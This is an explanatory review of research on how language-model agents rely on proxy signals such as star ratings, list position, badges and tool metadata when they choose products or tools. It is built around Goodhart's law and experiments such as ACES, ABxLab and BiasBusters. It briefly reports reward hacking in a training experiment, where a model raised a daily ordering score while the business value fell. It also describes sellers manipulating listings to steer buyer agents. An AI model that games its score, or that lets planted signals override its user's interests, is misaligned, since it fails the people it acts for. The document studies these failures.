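# How language-model agents rely on proxy signals when they make final decisions

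## What a proxy is and how a final decision can go wrong

A language-model agent is a language model that uses tools to take actions, such as searching, opening pages or buying, to complete a task for a user. People use agents to pick products, book services and find answers, and many of these tasks end in a choice among options. Researchers study how often an agent bases that choice on an easily read signal, such as a star rating, list position or badge, despite having better information.

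Suppose a user asks an agent to buy the more durable of two dehumidifiers. The agent opens both product pages and reads a detailed inspection report on each machine. In the inspectors' tests, machine A broke down after four months and machine B ran for the full year. But the agent buys machine A, which has 4.8 stars to machine B's 4.4.

In this example, durability is the target, meaning what the user wants the decision to achieve. The star rating is a proxy, an observable signal that stands in for the target and usually correlates with it. The rating is also salient, meaning it is easy to notice and read, regardless of how informative it is. The inspection reports are decisive evidence, meaning information that, if used correctly, identifies the option that best serves the target. The purchase is the final decision, the step at which the agent commits to an answer, purchase, diagnosis or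 order.

An agent's trajectory is the full record of its steps, from the request to the final action. Anthropic's guide to testing, *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, distinguishes the trajectory from the outcome. An agent may write that it has booked a flight, but the outcome is whether the reservation exists in the database. The guide also points out that testing an agent always means testing both the model and its harness, the software that gives the model tools, instructions and memory and runs its actions.

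Proxies relate to what the user cares about in different ways. The star rating is what Neth calls a correlated proxy in *Against Proxy Optimization*. The user doesn't care about the stars themselves but expects products with higher ratings to be more durable. A subset proxy covers only part of what matters, as when a user wants a laptop that is cheap, light and long-lasting and the agent sorts by price alone. A proxy can also include every relevant feature but combine them too simply, for example by giving price and weight equal importance when the user does not.

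Agents also rely on proxies outside shops. *Claim Laundering* (2026) describes how small, fast models that make individual decisions inside an agent follow the agent's own record of its actions even where evidence from the environment contradicts that record. The record is a proxy for what happened because it is usually accurate.

### Goodhart's law and its four variants

In a 1975 article on monetary policy, the economist Charles Goodhart wrote that a statistical pattern is liable to break down once people use it for control. People more often quote a later, shorter wording: when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure. Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart’s Law*, say a Goodhart effect occurs when optimisation causes the statistical relationship between a goal and its proxy to collapse. They describe four ways this can happen, and concede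 that their categories do not match what Goodhart originally discussed.

Regressional Goodhart comes from noise. If a rating equals quality plus random error, choosing the highest rating favors positive error as well as quality. An agent that picks the top-rated of four hundred kettles will probably get a good one, but not as good as its stars suggest, because some kettles reach the top when their reviewers happen to be generous. Manheim and Garrabrant regard this effect as unavoidable with any inexact measure. It is also fairly harmless, since the top-rated kettle is still the best choice if all the ratings are equally noisy and the agent knows nothing else.

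Extremal Goodhart occurs when a choice reaches values at which the proxy's usual relationship to the goal no longer holds. Among phone batteries priced between 15 and 40 dollars, a lower price may well mean better value. But an agent that applies this rule to a 3-dollar listing may be in a range where most sellers offer counterfeits. The relationship can change at a boundary, as it does here, or the rule can be too simple from the start. For example, picture quality may rise with megapixels among ordinary cameras, but a straight line fitted to those cameras will overrate one with ten times as many megapixels.

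Causal Goodhart requires someone to intervene, whereas noise and extreme values can mislead an agent through selection alone. Suppose careful sellers upload many photographs and also ship good products, so the number of photographs predicts quality. The marketplace's operators notice this and generate extra photographs for every listing. The products stay the same, and an agent that prefers listings with many photographs can no longer use the number to judge quality.

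Adversarial Goodhart occurs when other parties manipulate a proxy to serve their own goals. Sellers who know that agents buy by star rating can pay for five-star reviews, and sellers of poor products have the most to gain. This variant matters most for shopping agents, because the people who benefit from a signal can often change it.

John, Caldwell and colleagues (2023) proposed the broader term "proxy failure" in *Dead rats, dopamine, performance metrics, and peacock tails* as a common name for Goodhart's law and many similar laws and fallacies in economics, education, management and biology. The dead rats in the title refer to Hanoi in 1902, where French colonial officials paid one cent for every rat tail. Residents delivered thousands of tails, but tailless rats soon ran about the city, and some people bred rats for the bounty. John and colleagues modelled the term on "market failure",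 so it covers partial as well as complete divergence between proxy and goal. Neth uses the term for cases in which maximising a proxy leads to bad outcomes, and looks for the mathematical conditions under which that happens.

According to John and colleagues, pressure towards proxy failure arises when those measured by a proxy gain or lose by it and have many ways to raise it without serving the goal. Sellers in an online marketplace meet both conditions, but the dehumidifier purchase can go wrong without either. An agent buying one machine puts no noticeable pressure on star ratings, and it can misjudge honest ratings as easily as fake ones. Goodhart's law explains why a signal may get worse once many buyers rely on it, but not why an agent that has two inspection reports would rely on the signal at all.

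### How this differs from reward hacking

Several works, including *Large Language Models Hack Rewards, and Society* (2026), also treat reward hacking as an example of Goodhart's law. Reward hacking is a training failure in which a model raises the score used to train or evaluate it without doing what the score was meant to measure.

*Measuring and Teaching Language Model Agents to Act on Delayed Consequences* (2026) describes an experiment in which researchers trained models to reorder onions for a simulated business and scored each morning's order by itself. Training reliably raised that score but did not achieve its purpose. The value of the business over the full 90 days fell, and the gains did not carry over to stores outside the training set. This happened because orders affect one another. A supplier's minimum order ties together products that travel on the same truck, stock left over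 from one morning spoils on the next, and every order draws on the same cash. The score rewarded aggressive ordering of a single item, which led to deliveries being refused at the storage dock, up to 306 cases in a quarter in early prototypes.

In that experiment, the designers chose the proxy, and training changed the model until it scored well on that proxy. In the dehumidifier case, the model is not being trained, the star rating is one fact on a page, and the agent earns no score by following it. Choosing a product by its star rating therefore does not show that the model's training rewarded the wrong thing. The habit may still have come from training, if graders preferred answers that relied on ratings, but only evidence about the training could establish that.

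### Why choosing by a proxy is often sensible

Agents and people can hardly do without proxies. John and colleagues give three reasons, which also apply to shopping. First, many goals are impossible to observe directly. A buyer cannot see durability on a product page, for example. Second, nobody can predict everything that will later affect the goal, such as how damp the user's next flat will be. Third, choosing consistently requires a ranking, which reduces many features to a single order. Oliver Braganza's *Proxyeconomics, a theory and model of proxy-based competition and cultural evolution* (2022) adds the limits of time and money. Journal editors would like to know whether a study will replicate before they accept it, but that information does not yet exist, so they rely on a few reviewers.

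The inspection report is also a proxy, because it is an imperfect sign of how long a machine will last in somebody's home. It is more accurate than the star rating but takes longer to read, and whether the extra accuracy is worth the extra time depends on the case.

Whether an agent searches well before it chooses also depends on the marketplace. In *CAVEAT*, a set of simulated marketplaces for testing agents, Li, Epperson and colleagues (2026) observed that agents often stop after comparing a few acceptable products. The researchers call this a reasonable rule when the first results are an unbiased sample, but a liability when the marketplace decides what appears first.

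### A worked example with two products

We can use a small model to calculate how much quality an agent loses by choosing a product by its rating. Let V be a product's true quality, scaled so that products have mean 0 and variance 1. The agent cannot see V, but it sees a rating M, which equals V plus random error with variance 1, and an inspection report D, which equals V plus random error with variance 0.25. The errors are independent and all the distributions are normal. This model adds a more accurate signal, D, to Manheim and Garrabrant's simple model of regressional Goodhart, in which the metric equals the goal plus noise.

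The best estimate of V weights each piece of information by its precision, which is 1 divided by the variance. The rating has a precision of 1 and the report has a precision of 1/0.25 = 4. The background knowledge that products average 0 also counts, with a precision of 1. The estimate is therefore

(1 × 0 + 1 × M + 4 × D) / (1 + 1 + 4) = (M + 4D) / 6.

Product A has a very high rating (M = 2) and an average report (D = 0). Product B has M = 0.5 and D = 1. The estimated quality is 2/6 = 0.33 for A and 4.5/6 = 0.75 for B. An agent that buys by rating alone takes A and gives up 0.42 of expected quality, a little under half a standard deviation.

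Suppose the sellers now inflate their ratings. This does damage when the inflation is unequal, because it then acts as extra noise. If every seller added the same amount, the order of the products would not change and a buyer could subtract it. If unequal inflation raises the variance of the rating's error from 1 to 4, the rating's precision drops to 0.25 and the best estimate becomes (0.25M + 4D) / 5.25.

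| Product | Rating M | Report D | Best estimate, honest ratings | Best estimate, inflated ratings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 0 | 0.33 | 0.10 |
| B | 0.5 | 1 | 0.75 | 0.79 |

The two ratings are the same in both markets, so an agent that goes by rating buys A each time, even though the loss from buying A has grown from 0.42 to 0.69.

The pair in the table is a hard case because the two signals disagree. Over many random pairs of products, a buyer who always takes the higher rating does reasonably well. When ratings are honest, this buyer gets an average quality of 0.40, compared with 0.52 for a buyer who uses the best estimate and 0 for one who tosses a coin. Buying by rating is therefore the better policy if reading two reports takes more effort than a 0.12 gain in quality is worth. When ratings are inflated, the rating buyer's average falls to 0.25 while the buyer who uses the best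 estimate still gets 0.51, which raises the gain from reading to 0.26. The agent in the dehumidifier case had already read the reports, so saving that effort can't justify its reliance on the rating.

### What a study must show

A single purchase reveals very little about how an agent chose. Even with honest ratings, product B has only about a 76% chance of being truly better than A, so roughly one buyer of A in four does well by luck. An agent that buys A may have followed the rating. It may also have skipped the reports, misread them, preferred the brand or taken whatever came first in the list. To establish the full pattern, a study has to meet three conditions:

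1. The agent held decisive evidence when it made its final decision.
2. It chose against that evidence.
3. It did so because of a proxy.

Most designs meet only one or two of them.

It can be hard to establish that an agent had the evidence it needed. *Where Scientific Search Agents Fail* (2026) tracks whether agents saw the right document in their search results and whether they tried to inspect it. Some agents inspected it and still answered wrongly, but the text they got back may not have contained enough to answer the question. An agent can also have enough text and fail to understand it. *Reading Right, Acting Wrong* (2026), a study of fast decision models that produce no written reasoning, therefore uses separate probe questions to distinguish failures of comprehension from failures of decision.

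To say that an agent chose against the evidence, researchers need a standard for the right choice. They can build tasks with exactly one best option, or they can score the agent's choices against a reference policy, which is a computed decision rule such as (M + 4D) / 6. Studies of search agents often have such a standard because the correct answer is known. *SearchAuditor* (2026) reports that the correct answer appeared word for word in the retrieved text in 25.0% of all failures. *Diagnosing Search Behavior and Failure Modes in Long-Horizon Search Agents* (2026) calls such cases utilization gaps, as opposed to retrieval gaps, in which the agent never obtained the evidence. The agent may still have lacked the evidence it needed in some of these cases, since the right name can appear in a text that gives no reason to prefer it. Neither the 25.0% figure nor the term "utilization gap" implies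 that a proxy led the agent to a different answer.

Work that looks for beliefs inside the model has the same gap. In *The belief-action gap in language model agents*, Okcu, Wang and colleagues (2026) placed agents in simple grid worlds described in text and found that the agents often represented information about their situation more reliably than they acted on it. The researchers note that their measurements do not identify the cause of each failure.

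To show that a proxy caused a choice, researchers need a matched control, a second version of the test with the same options and facts but without the feature under study. Li and colleagues ran such a comparison with 60 episodes per version. They moved one inferior product from its normal position to a sponsored slot near the top of the results and changed nothing else. The agent visited the product in 45 episodes before the move and 60 after it, and bought it in 0 episodes before and 48 after. The 15 extra episodes with a visit cannot account for 48 purchases, so the prominent position must have changed how agents treated a product they had seen. The counts do not show how many of the 48 purchases came after the agent had also examined the best product.

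In the same work, Li and colleagues identified 23 failed episodes in which the agent found the best product and then rejected it because it misread, forgot or misjudged a fact. Most often, it confused the list price with the price actually payable. The agent chose against evidence that was available to it, but the recorded cause is a factual error. One could argue that the agent used the list price as a proxy for the payable price. Reviewing the trajectories afterwards cannot establish which description is correct.

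Accuracy is a poor substitute for a causal test, because two agents can make similar numbers of mistakes while using a signal in opposite ways. In *Language Models Give Group-Linked Fields the Wrong Weight* (2026), a study in which models rank patients, two sets of examples led to similar error rates, 27.3% and 25.8%, but the models' reliance on a field linked to the patients' group was +10.1 points with one set and −8.1 with the other.

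An agent can also be right to respond to a rating. In the worked example, the best estimate rises by a sixth of a point for each point of M, and if A's rating were above 4.5, A would be the right choice despite its report. An experiment in which agents buy a product more often when its rating is higher shows that ratings affect their choices, but not whether the effect is too large. For a stricter test, researchers could give an agent both reports, check that it understands them, and offer it A and B once with equal ratings and once with ratings of 2 and 0.5. B is the better choice both times, so an agent that consistently buys B when the ratings are equal and A when they differ would meet all three conditions.

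## Randomised experiments on which signals decide an agent's choice

Researchers can test whether a signal affects an agent's choice by changing the signal at random while keeping the options the same. They show an agent the same products hundreds of times while shuffling positions on the page, moving a badge from one listing to another, or raising and lowering prices and ratings. If agents buy a product more often when it has a randomly assigned badge, the badge must be the reason. Sales records from a real shop could not establish this, because products with badges there may also be better or more popular.

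### Reading an effect from a choice model

Experimenters often vary several signals at once and then separate their effects with a statistical model called a conditional logit. The model gives each option j a score U, which adds up the option's features, each multiplied by a weight. The chance of choosing option j is

P(j) = exp(U_j) / [exp(U_1) + exp(U_2) + … + exp(U_n)],

where n is the number of options. The researchers look for the weights that best reproduce the choices they observed. If a feature has weight β, adding one unit of it multiplies the odds of selection by exp(β), where the odds are p / (1 − p).

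*What Is Your AI Agent Buying?* (Allouah, Besbes and colleagues, 2025) describes ACES, a simulated shop. For Claude Sonnet 4, an "Overall Pick" badge had a weight of 1.06, which multiplies the odds of a purchase by exp(1.06), or about 2.89. For a product that the agent buys 10% of the time (odds of 0.111), the badge raises the chance of a purchase to 24.3% (odds of 0.321).

The same weight can add a different number of percentage points depending on what else influences the choice. The badge would raise a product's chance of being chosen from 50% to 74%, but it would raise a product already chosen 90% of the time only to 96%.

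### ACES: eight products on one page

In ACES, the agent sees a screenshot of eight products in two rows of four. The listings come from Amazon and cover eight categories, from toothpaste to washing machines. The prompt asks for a good product for a typical person with no particular requirements. The agent can't open product pages, so it has only the information in the screenshot.

Allouah and colleagues generated 500 random layouts per category. They shuffled the products' positions, assigned "Sponsored", "Overall Pick" and "Only X Remaining" tags at random, and altered each product's price, rating and number of reviews. They released the first results in August 2025 and revised them in October. The main experiment used Claude Sonnet 4, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, all without extended reasoning.

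The table applies the formula above to their estimated weights. Each entry is the new chance of selection for a product that started at 10%.

| Change to the listing | Claude Sonnet 4 | GPT-4.1 | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moves from bottom row to top row | 27.4% | 24.0% | 13.5% |
| Gains "Overall Pick" badge | 24.3% | 19.9% | 42.6% |
| Gains "Sponsored" tag | 8.9% | 8.0% | 7.9% |
| Rating rises by 0.1 stars | 15.4% | 20.3% | 16.0% |
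| Number of reviews doubles | 12.9% | 15.6% | 13.6% |
| Price falls by 10% | 11.6% | 11.6% | 12.3% |

All three models responded to price, ratings and reviews in the direction expected of a sensible shopper, but an extra tenth of a star affected their choices more than a 10% discount. For GPT-4.1, that tenth of a star offset a 67% price increase.

The researchers shuffled the products' positions, so position carried no information, yet it had some of the largest effects. If all eight products were identical, an unbiased agent would choose each position 12.5% of the time. Based on the estimated weights, GPT-4.1 would choose the top left corner 37% of the time and the bottom right corner 4%. The other models favoured different positions. Claude Sonnet 4 would most often choose the second column of the top row, at 27%, and Gemini 2.5 Flash the third column of the top row, at 20%.

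The penalty for the "Sponsored" tag applies when a product's position on the page doesn't change. In a real shop, an advertiser usually also gets a better position, and the CAVEAT comparison suggests that this can outweigh the penalty.

To test whether the agents had trouble reading screenshots, Allouah and colleagues gave them the same information as a plain text list of products. The position effects remained, and the badge had a stronger effect than before. With the badge, a product otherwise chosen 10% of the time would be chosen 58.4% of the time by Claude Sonnet 4, 55.6% by GPT-4.1 and 72.7% by Gemini 2.5 Flash.

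Telling the agents to ignore position had a limited effect. In the screenshot version, the weight on top-row placement fell from 1.25 to 1.04 for Claude Sonnet 4 and from 1.08 to 0.98 for GPT-4.1. When the prompt added that the user was price sensitive, the weight on the shop's endorsement badge dropped to about zero for both models, and the weight on price more than tripled. These agents relied on the badge mainly when the user had given no criterion.

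#### Tests with one best option

Allouah and colleagues also ran tests in which all eight listings were identical except that one was slightly cheaper or had a slightly higher rating. An agent choosing at random would miss the best listing 87.5% of the time. When one listing was 1% cheaper, Claude Sonnet 3.5 missed it in 63.7% of trials, GPT-4.1 in 9.3% and Claude Sonnet 4 in 0.5%. When one listing had an extra 0.1 stars, GPT-4o missed it in 71.7% of trials, Claude Sonnet 4 in 28.7% and GPT-4.1 in 15.1%, while Gemini 2.5 Flash always chose it.

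In explaining these mistakes, some agents treated all the listings as the same. Others noticed the cheaper one but rejected it, saying that they preferred the "standard" price or that the discount was probably a display error. In these tests the agents gave a signal too little weight, which is the opposite of the failure in the dehumidifier example.

#### What happened when sellers changed their listings

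To test whether sellers could exploit these habits, the researchers picked one product per category and asked GPT-4.1, acting for the seller, to rewrite the product's title. They gave the model the page, the product's features and each competitor's sales, and told it not to invent features. The buying agents then shopped again with the same shuffled layouts.

After the rewrite, the product's market share rose by an average of 2.7 percentage points with Claude Sonnet 4 as the buyer, 5.6 with GPT-4.1 and 4.8 with Gemini 2.5 Flash. About three quarters of the rewrites made no statistically significant difference, and a few made a large one. The largest gain with GPT-4.1 was 21.8 points, for a desk pad whose new title began with its size and material and moved "Non-Slip Waterproof" forward. The same title gained 5.3 points with Claude Sonnet 4 and a statistically insignificant 2.0 with Gemini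 2.5 Flash.

A new version of a model can shift sales between products just as much. When Google replaced a preview version of Gemini 2.5 Flash with the official release, the model's slight preference for the bottom row became a clear preference for the top row. The best-selling office lamp and toilet paper also changed, even though the products stayed the same.

### ABxLab: two product pages and an inserted sentence

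*A Framework for Studying AI Agent Behavior* (Cherep, Ma and colleagues, 2025) tested agents that had to move between pages, whereas agents in ACES choose from a single screen. Its system, ABxLab, sits between the agent and a website and alters each page before the agent sees it. The site was a simulated shop, and the agent began with two product pages open in separate tabs. The agent was instructed to visit both, record useful information in its memory, and put the best product in the cart.

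The researchers inserted one of ten sentences under a product's title. Some were endorsements, such as a claim that Wirecutter, a product-review site, had named the product its top pick. Others were sales talk ("This product is a best seller!"), offers ("Buy 1 Get 1 Free") or warnings, such as a notice that a newer version existed. The researchers call these nudges, meaning changes in how options appear that steer a choice without removing any option. They combined the ten sentences with 50 product pairs and three conditions (no sentence, a sentence on one product, a sentence on the other). In total, they ran more than 80,000 trials on 17 models.

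They then repeated the experiment with new pairs of products that had equal ratings, and again after making the prices equal too. The table gives results for five of the models. Each number is the gap, in percentage points, between the two products' chances of being chosen, so a gap of 60 means the agent chose one product about 80% of the time and the other 20%.

| Model | Higher rating | Lower price | Lower price, equal ratings | Nudge | Nudge, equal ratings | Nudge, equal ratings and prices |
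|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 61.8 | 24.5 | 75.5 | 13.4 | 21.7 | 53.3 |
| o3 | 77.6 | 15.2 | 83.3 | 7.7 | 18.7 | 48.4 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 48.8 | 33.8 | 75.1 | 31.2 | 36.8 | 55.8 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 46.7 | 32.5 | 20.4 | 37.2 | 43.8 | 55.9 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 64.7 | 30.2 | 93.2 | 1.4 | 2.4 | 9.7 |

The higher rating had a statistically significant effect on choice in 15 of the 17 models. The exceptions were Claude 3.5 Haiku and GPT-4.1 Nano, which chose largely by viewing order. GPT-4.1 Nano almost always bought the first product it saw.

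#### Do agents check the rating, then the price, then the nudge?

Cherep and colleagues suggest that agents choose by rating if the ratings differ, by price if the ratings are equal, and by the nudge if ratings and prices are both equal. The results for GPT-5 and o3 fit this pattern well, but those for Claude Sonnet 4 fit it less well, because a nudge moved its choices more than a lower price did even when the ratings differed.

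An agent that adds up all the signals would produce much the same pattern. Suppose a higher rating adds 3 to a product's score in the logit model, a lower price adds 1.5, and the better-rated product is the cheaper one in half of the pairs. The agent buys the better-rated product 98.9% of the time when it is also cheaper and 81.8% of the time when it is more expensive. Averaged over both kinds of pair, the agent's purchase rate is 81 percentage points higher for the better-rated product than for the other, but only 17 points higher for the cheaper product than for the more expensive one. When ratings are equal, the gap for price grows to 64 points, although the agent's weights haven't changed. A larger price effect at equal ratings therefore does not show that agents look at prices only after ratings.

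A further test, which varied the size of the differences between products, gives better evidence that the agents followed a simple rule. They were more likely to choose a product if it was cheaper, but making it much cheaper added little. The agents seemed to respond mostly to which product was cheaper, not to the size of the saving. An agent that weighed price against other features would respond more to a large saving than to a small one.

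The researchers also compared the hierarchy with the agents' written reasoning. Each agent wrote down its thoughts and notes before every action, and GPT-4o judged from these records which attributes the agent mentioned and which decided the purchase. The attributes that agents mentioned broadly matched those that had affected their choices, but the full order of rating, price and nudge was hard to find in the text. Cherep and colleagues regard this check as preliminary and trust the experiments more, because written reasoning may not reflect how a model decides and GPT-4o often filed the deciding factor under "other".

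#### Comparison with people and with stated preferences

Thirty people each made 50 choices from the same pairs. A higher rating gave a product an advantage of 5 points, a lower price 9.4 points and a nudge 9.9 points. Only the nudge's effect was statistically significant. Most agents reacted far more strongly. The people's weaker reactions don't show that they shop better, because ignoring a real difference in price or quality also leads to bad choices.

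Some of the nudges contain useful information. A free second item is worth money, and a warning that a product cannot be returned is a reason to avoid it. But agents also responded strongly to "Buy 1 Get 1 Free" on mirrors and digital cameras, even though few buyers need two.

As in ACES, a stated preference could override the other signals. Expert endorsements had almost no effect when agents were told in the prompt that the user didn't trust expert recommendations. When told that the user valued them highly, agents followed the endorsement almost every time and gave little weight to price or rating. Rating effects were even larger in a smaller test of six models with three products per choice, ranging from 74 points for Claude Sonnet 4 to 98 for o3.

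### A game with hidden information

Shoppers in ABxLab could read both pages without giving anything up, unlike in real searches. *LLM Agents Are Hypersensitive to Nudges* (Cherep, Maes and Singh, 2025) tests what agents do when they must give up points for information. It adapts a game that psychologists designed for people. The player sees a table with a column for each basket and a row for each type of prize. Each prize has a known value, such as 17 points for prize D and 1 point for prize A, and the values always add up to 30. Each cell contains the number of prizes of that type in that basket, from 0 to 10, but the number is hidden. The player usually loses 2 points for each cell they uncover. They then choose a basket and earn the total value of its prizes, minus the points lost uncovering cells.

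A good player uncovers a few cells in the most valuable rows and then stops. Choosing at random earns 150 points on average, and the best possible strategy earns about 184. The 2025 version covers eight models, including GPT-3.5 Turbo, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o3-Mini. GPT-3.5 Turbo almost always chose without uncovering anything. GPT-4o Mini often uncovered whole rows or columns, and in one set of games it earned only 143 points, less than the average for guessing. In the same games, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet earned about 163, close to the 161 that people earned.

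#### Defaults and suggestions

In some games the player could accept a default basket before uncovering any cells. The default was always the basket that held the most prizes, regardless of their value. People chose this basket 51% of the time when it wasn't offered as the default and 88% when it was. For GPT-4o, GPT-4o Mini, Claude 3 Haiku and o3-Mini, the rate rose to 100% when it was the default.

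Accepting the default worked well. In games with a default, these four models earned an estimated 179.5 points each, slightly more than the 174.9 that people earned. The number of prizes was a useful proxy for their value, and accepting the default saved the cost of looking.

Suggestions were less useful. At the start of some games, a message recommended a randomly chosen basket out of six and revealed its largest cell. People took the suggestion 37% of the time. Every model took it more often, from 62% for Gemini 1.5 Flash to 99% for Claude 3 Haiku, and every model earned significantly less than people. How well an agent does by accepting whatever it is offered depends on who chose the offer and why.

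#### Misleading highlights

In a third group of games, uncovering a cell in one row deducted 1 point instead of 3. The researchers picked the row at random, so the smaller deduction often applied to a prize that was hardly worth checking. A row worth 1 point per prize can change a basket's total by at most 10 points, while a row worth 16 points per prize can change it by 160, so saving 2 points per cell is a poor reason to start with the less valuable row.

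In June 2026, Cherep, Maes and Singh published a revised version, *AI agents are sensitive to nudges*, covering 14 models, including members of the GPT-5, Claude 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 families. Dolan (2026) reports in *AI models are far more susceptible to misleading nudges than humans* that people followed misleading highlights 57% of the time, while most of the models did so 83 to 100% of the time. In the 2025 version, following a highlight meant uncovering the first cell in the discounted row. The result therefore concerns where agents begin their search, and an agent that starts in the wrong row can still choose the right basket.

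Defaults also influenced the newer models. GPT-5 Mini, for example, took the default basket 99% of the time. More reasoning made the most advanced models less sensitive to nudges but required considerably more computation.

*A Dual-Process Perspective on Nudge Susceptibility in LLM-Based GUI Agents* (2026) reports a similar pattern in agents that use graphical interfaces. Six models choosing between two products picked the target product about 50% of the time when neither had an advantage. When the page preselected the target, they picked it 92% of the time without reasoning and 86% with a high level of reasoning. Reasoning made the models more susceptible to a second kind of nudge, which appealed to social influence.

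### The same design applied to tools

Agents also choose among tools. An agent that needs a weather forecast may have five services available, but it usually sees only their metadata (names, descriptions and required inputs), not how accurate or fast they are.

#### BiasBusters: services that do the same job

In *BiasBusters*, Blankenstein, Yu and colleagues (2025) assembled ten groups of five interchangeable online services and wrote 100 requests for each group. They ran every request five times, rotating the list so that each service appeared once in every position. They measured bias as the share of choices that would have to move to another service for all five to be chosen equally often. If an agent chose one service 60% of the time and the other four 10% each, the bias would be 0.4. The maximum with five services is 0.8.

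The researchers calculated this number separately for services and list positions. An agent that always picked the same service would score 0.8 for services and 0 for positions, while one that always picked the top of the list would score 0 and 0.8. The tested models fell between these extremes. DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp relied more on position (0.50, against 0.25 for services), and Qwen3 235B relied more on the service (0.33, against 0.17 for position). GPT-4.1 mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored above 0.3 on both. Most of the larger models tended to choose the same services as one another.

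To find out what drove these preferences, Blankenstein and colleagues replaced parts of the metadata with random text. Changing the descriptions shifted choices substantially. Changing only the names had a smaller and less consistent effect, and changing only the text that explained the inputs had the least effect. Across the 50 services, the best predictor of popularity was how closely a service's description resembled the request, but all the measured features together explained less than 40% of the variation.

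In a further experiment, the researchers continued training a small model, Qwen3-8B, on text full of references to one service. The model's use of that service rose from 0.6% to 12.8%. Familiarity from training can therefore act as a signal too, although the model still chose other services most of the time.

#### The 2026 study of tool metadata

In *Which Metadata Matters for LLM Tool Selection in MCP?*, Li, Qiao and Gao (2026) built tools that were identical except for one field, whereas the services in BiasBusters differed in many ways at once. MCP, the Model Context Protocol, is a standard way of connecting applications to tools. The researchers varied the server name, the tool name, the description or the parameter schema, which lists the inputs a tool accepts. Their five tasks included sending an email and placing an order. They ran the experiments in August and September 2026 on GPT-5.4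 mini, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 3.5 Flash, DeepSeek V4 Pro and Qwen3.7-Plus, with reasoning switched off or at its lowest setting.

The parameter schema had the largest and most consistent effect. With three tools to choose from, a schema change had a median weight of 3.82, which multiplies the odds of selection by about 46. The median for server names was 1.48, which multiplies the odds by about 4. Both medians include only estimates that were clearly different from zero. Descriptions that explained the inputs also helped, while tool names rarely mattered. When three tools for creating an issue on a software project differed only in their tool names, four of the five models picked the first one listed in 79 to 96% of trials.

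This seems to contradict BiasBusters, where changes to the inputs mattered least, but the two studies changed different things. BiasBusters scrambled the explanations of the inputs and used older models, whereas Li, Qiao and Gao changed the names and arrangement of the inputs themselves.

The models seemed to prefer tools whose schemas fit the information in the request. When an email tool's recipient field was named "recipient_id" instead of "to", the tool's share of choices fell to between 1 and 10%. With the name "receiver", it kept between 35 and 51%. This is probably because "recipient_id" sounds like an account number, and the requests supplied an email address. Adding the same explanation of the field to both tools removed the disadvantage. All five models also preferred separate fields for a software project's owner and name when the request gave them separately. When the request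 gave them as a single path, the preference weakened in all five and reversed in Qwen3.7-Plus.

### Which results predate current models

None of the models in ACES, ABxLab or BiasBusters is current, and some, such as GPT-3.5 Turbo and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, were already old when the researchers tested them. The game with hidden cells now includes models from late 2025, but its detailed results on earnings and suggestions come from the earlier models. The study of tool metadata is the most recent experiment described here, but it tested models with little or no reasoning.

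The exact weights in the older experiments are a poor guide to what an agent would buy today. A single update to Gemini 2.5 Flash changed its preferred row. The simplest mistakes also became rarer between generations. Claude Sonnet 3.5 failed to spot a 1% discount 63.7% of the time, compared with 0.5% for Claude Sonnet 4. Agents have remained sensitive for longer to position and defaults, which both still had large effects in experiments published in September and October 2026.

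### Which of the three conditions this design can meet

Random assignment reliably shows whether a signal changes agents' choices on average, but not whether it decided a particular purchase. If a badge raises a product's share of purchases from 10% to 24%, roughly 10 of every 24 buyers would have bought the product anyway, and an agent's trajectory does not show whether it was one of them.

These experiments are much weaker at showing whether the agent had decisive evidence. In ACES, the price, rating and reviews were among the best information available. ABxLab's product pages had longer descriptions, but these contained no planted fact that made one product better, and many agents decided without scrolling down. Players in the game with hidden cells could buy decisive evidence, but those who accepted the default straight away never had it. In BiasBusters, every service could do the job,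 so no choice was wrong.

Relying strongly on a rating may be correct when an agent has no better evidence. In the earlier worked example, an agent with the ratings but no inspection reports would best estimate a product's quality as half its rating, so it should buy the higher-rated product every time. By that standard, an agent in ABxLab that nearly always bought the higher-rated of two otherwise similar products was choosing well, and the people who barely responded to ratings were not. Cherep and colleagues point to research showing that customer ratings often correlate poorly with more objective measures of quality, which would weaken the case for relying on them. Their experiment could not show whether the agents chose well, because it had no independent measure of which product was better.

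One comparison in the tool study comes closer to meeting all three conditions. Li, Qiao and Gao asked for an email with a copy to a second person and offered two tools, only one of which had a field for copies. All five models chose that tool in every valid trial, even when it was listed second. When the researchers renamed its recipient field to "recipient_id", three of the models chose it in only 53 to 67% of trials and otherwise picked the other tool, which could not send the copy. The models could still see which tool had a field for copies, and the change of name caused the switch. But if those three models took "recipient_id" to mean an account number that they did not have, both tools would have seemed unsuitable. Repeating the test with a note that the field accepts email addresses would show whether the name alone was enough to mislead them.

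## Experiments that show how much weight a signal deserves

Ratings and review counts usually carry some information about quality, so the strong reactions to them in ACES and ABxLab may not be mistakes. To find out, researchers need a task in which they know how the signal relates to the target. They can then calculate how far the signal should move a choice and compare that with how far it does. A signal that predicts nothing, such as a product's place in a shuffled list, should have no effect. For a partly informative signal, researchers must calculate the right effect, as in the earlier two-product example, and the result depends on what the agent could have known. An agent that has never seen how a field relates to the outcome can only guess from the field's name.

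### Patients whose true risk is known

Zengqing Wu and Chuan Xiao built such a task for *Language Models Give Group-Linked Fields the Wrong Weight*. They generated artificial patients, each described by numbers with clinical names, and asked a model which of two patients should have priority. In the main version, each patient had twelve fields, eight of which always contributed to true risk. The other four tended to be higher in one of two groups, which stood in for a protected attribute such as race and were hidden from the model. The researchers chose how much these four group-linked fields added to true risk, which in some versions was nothing.

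To measure reliance, Wu and Xiao took one patient from each pair and replaced the values in the four group-linked fields with those the patient would have had in the other group. They changed nothing else. If a model picks the patient 60% of the time with one set of values and 40% with the other, its reliance on the fields is 20 percentage points. Wu and Xiao averaged this over 99 pairs and showed each pair in both orders, so that a preference for whichever patient came first would cancel out.

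#### Calculating the right amount of reliance

The researchers made the same swap for two reference policies. The first is the true rule that produced the risk scores. Its reliance is exactly zero when the group-linked fields add nothing to risk. The second, called the learner, is a statistical model fitted to the eighty example patients and risk scores in the language model's prompt. It starts with every field's weight near zero, adjusts the weights to fit the examples, and picks the patient with the higher predicted risk. The learner is the fairer standard because it has to estimate the weights from the same examples as the language model. It still has an advantage, because the researchers gave it the form of the true rule (a weighted sum of the fields) and the amount of random error in the scores.

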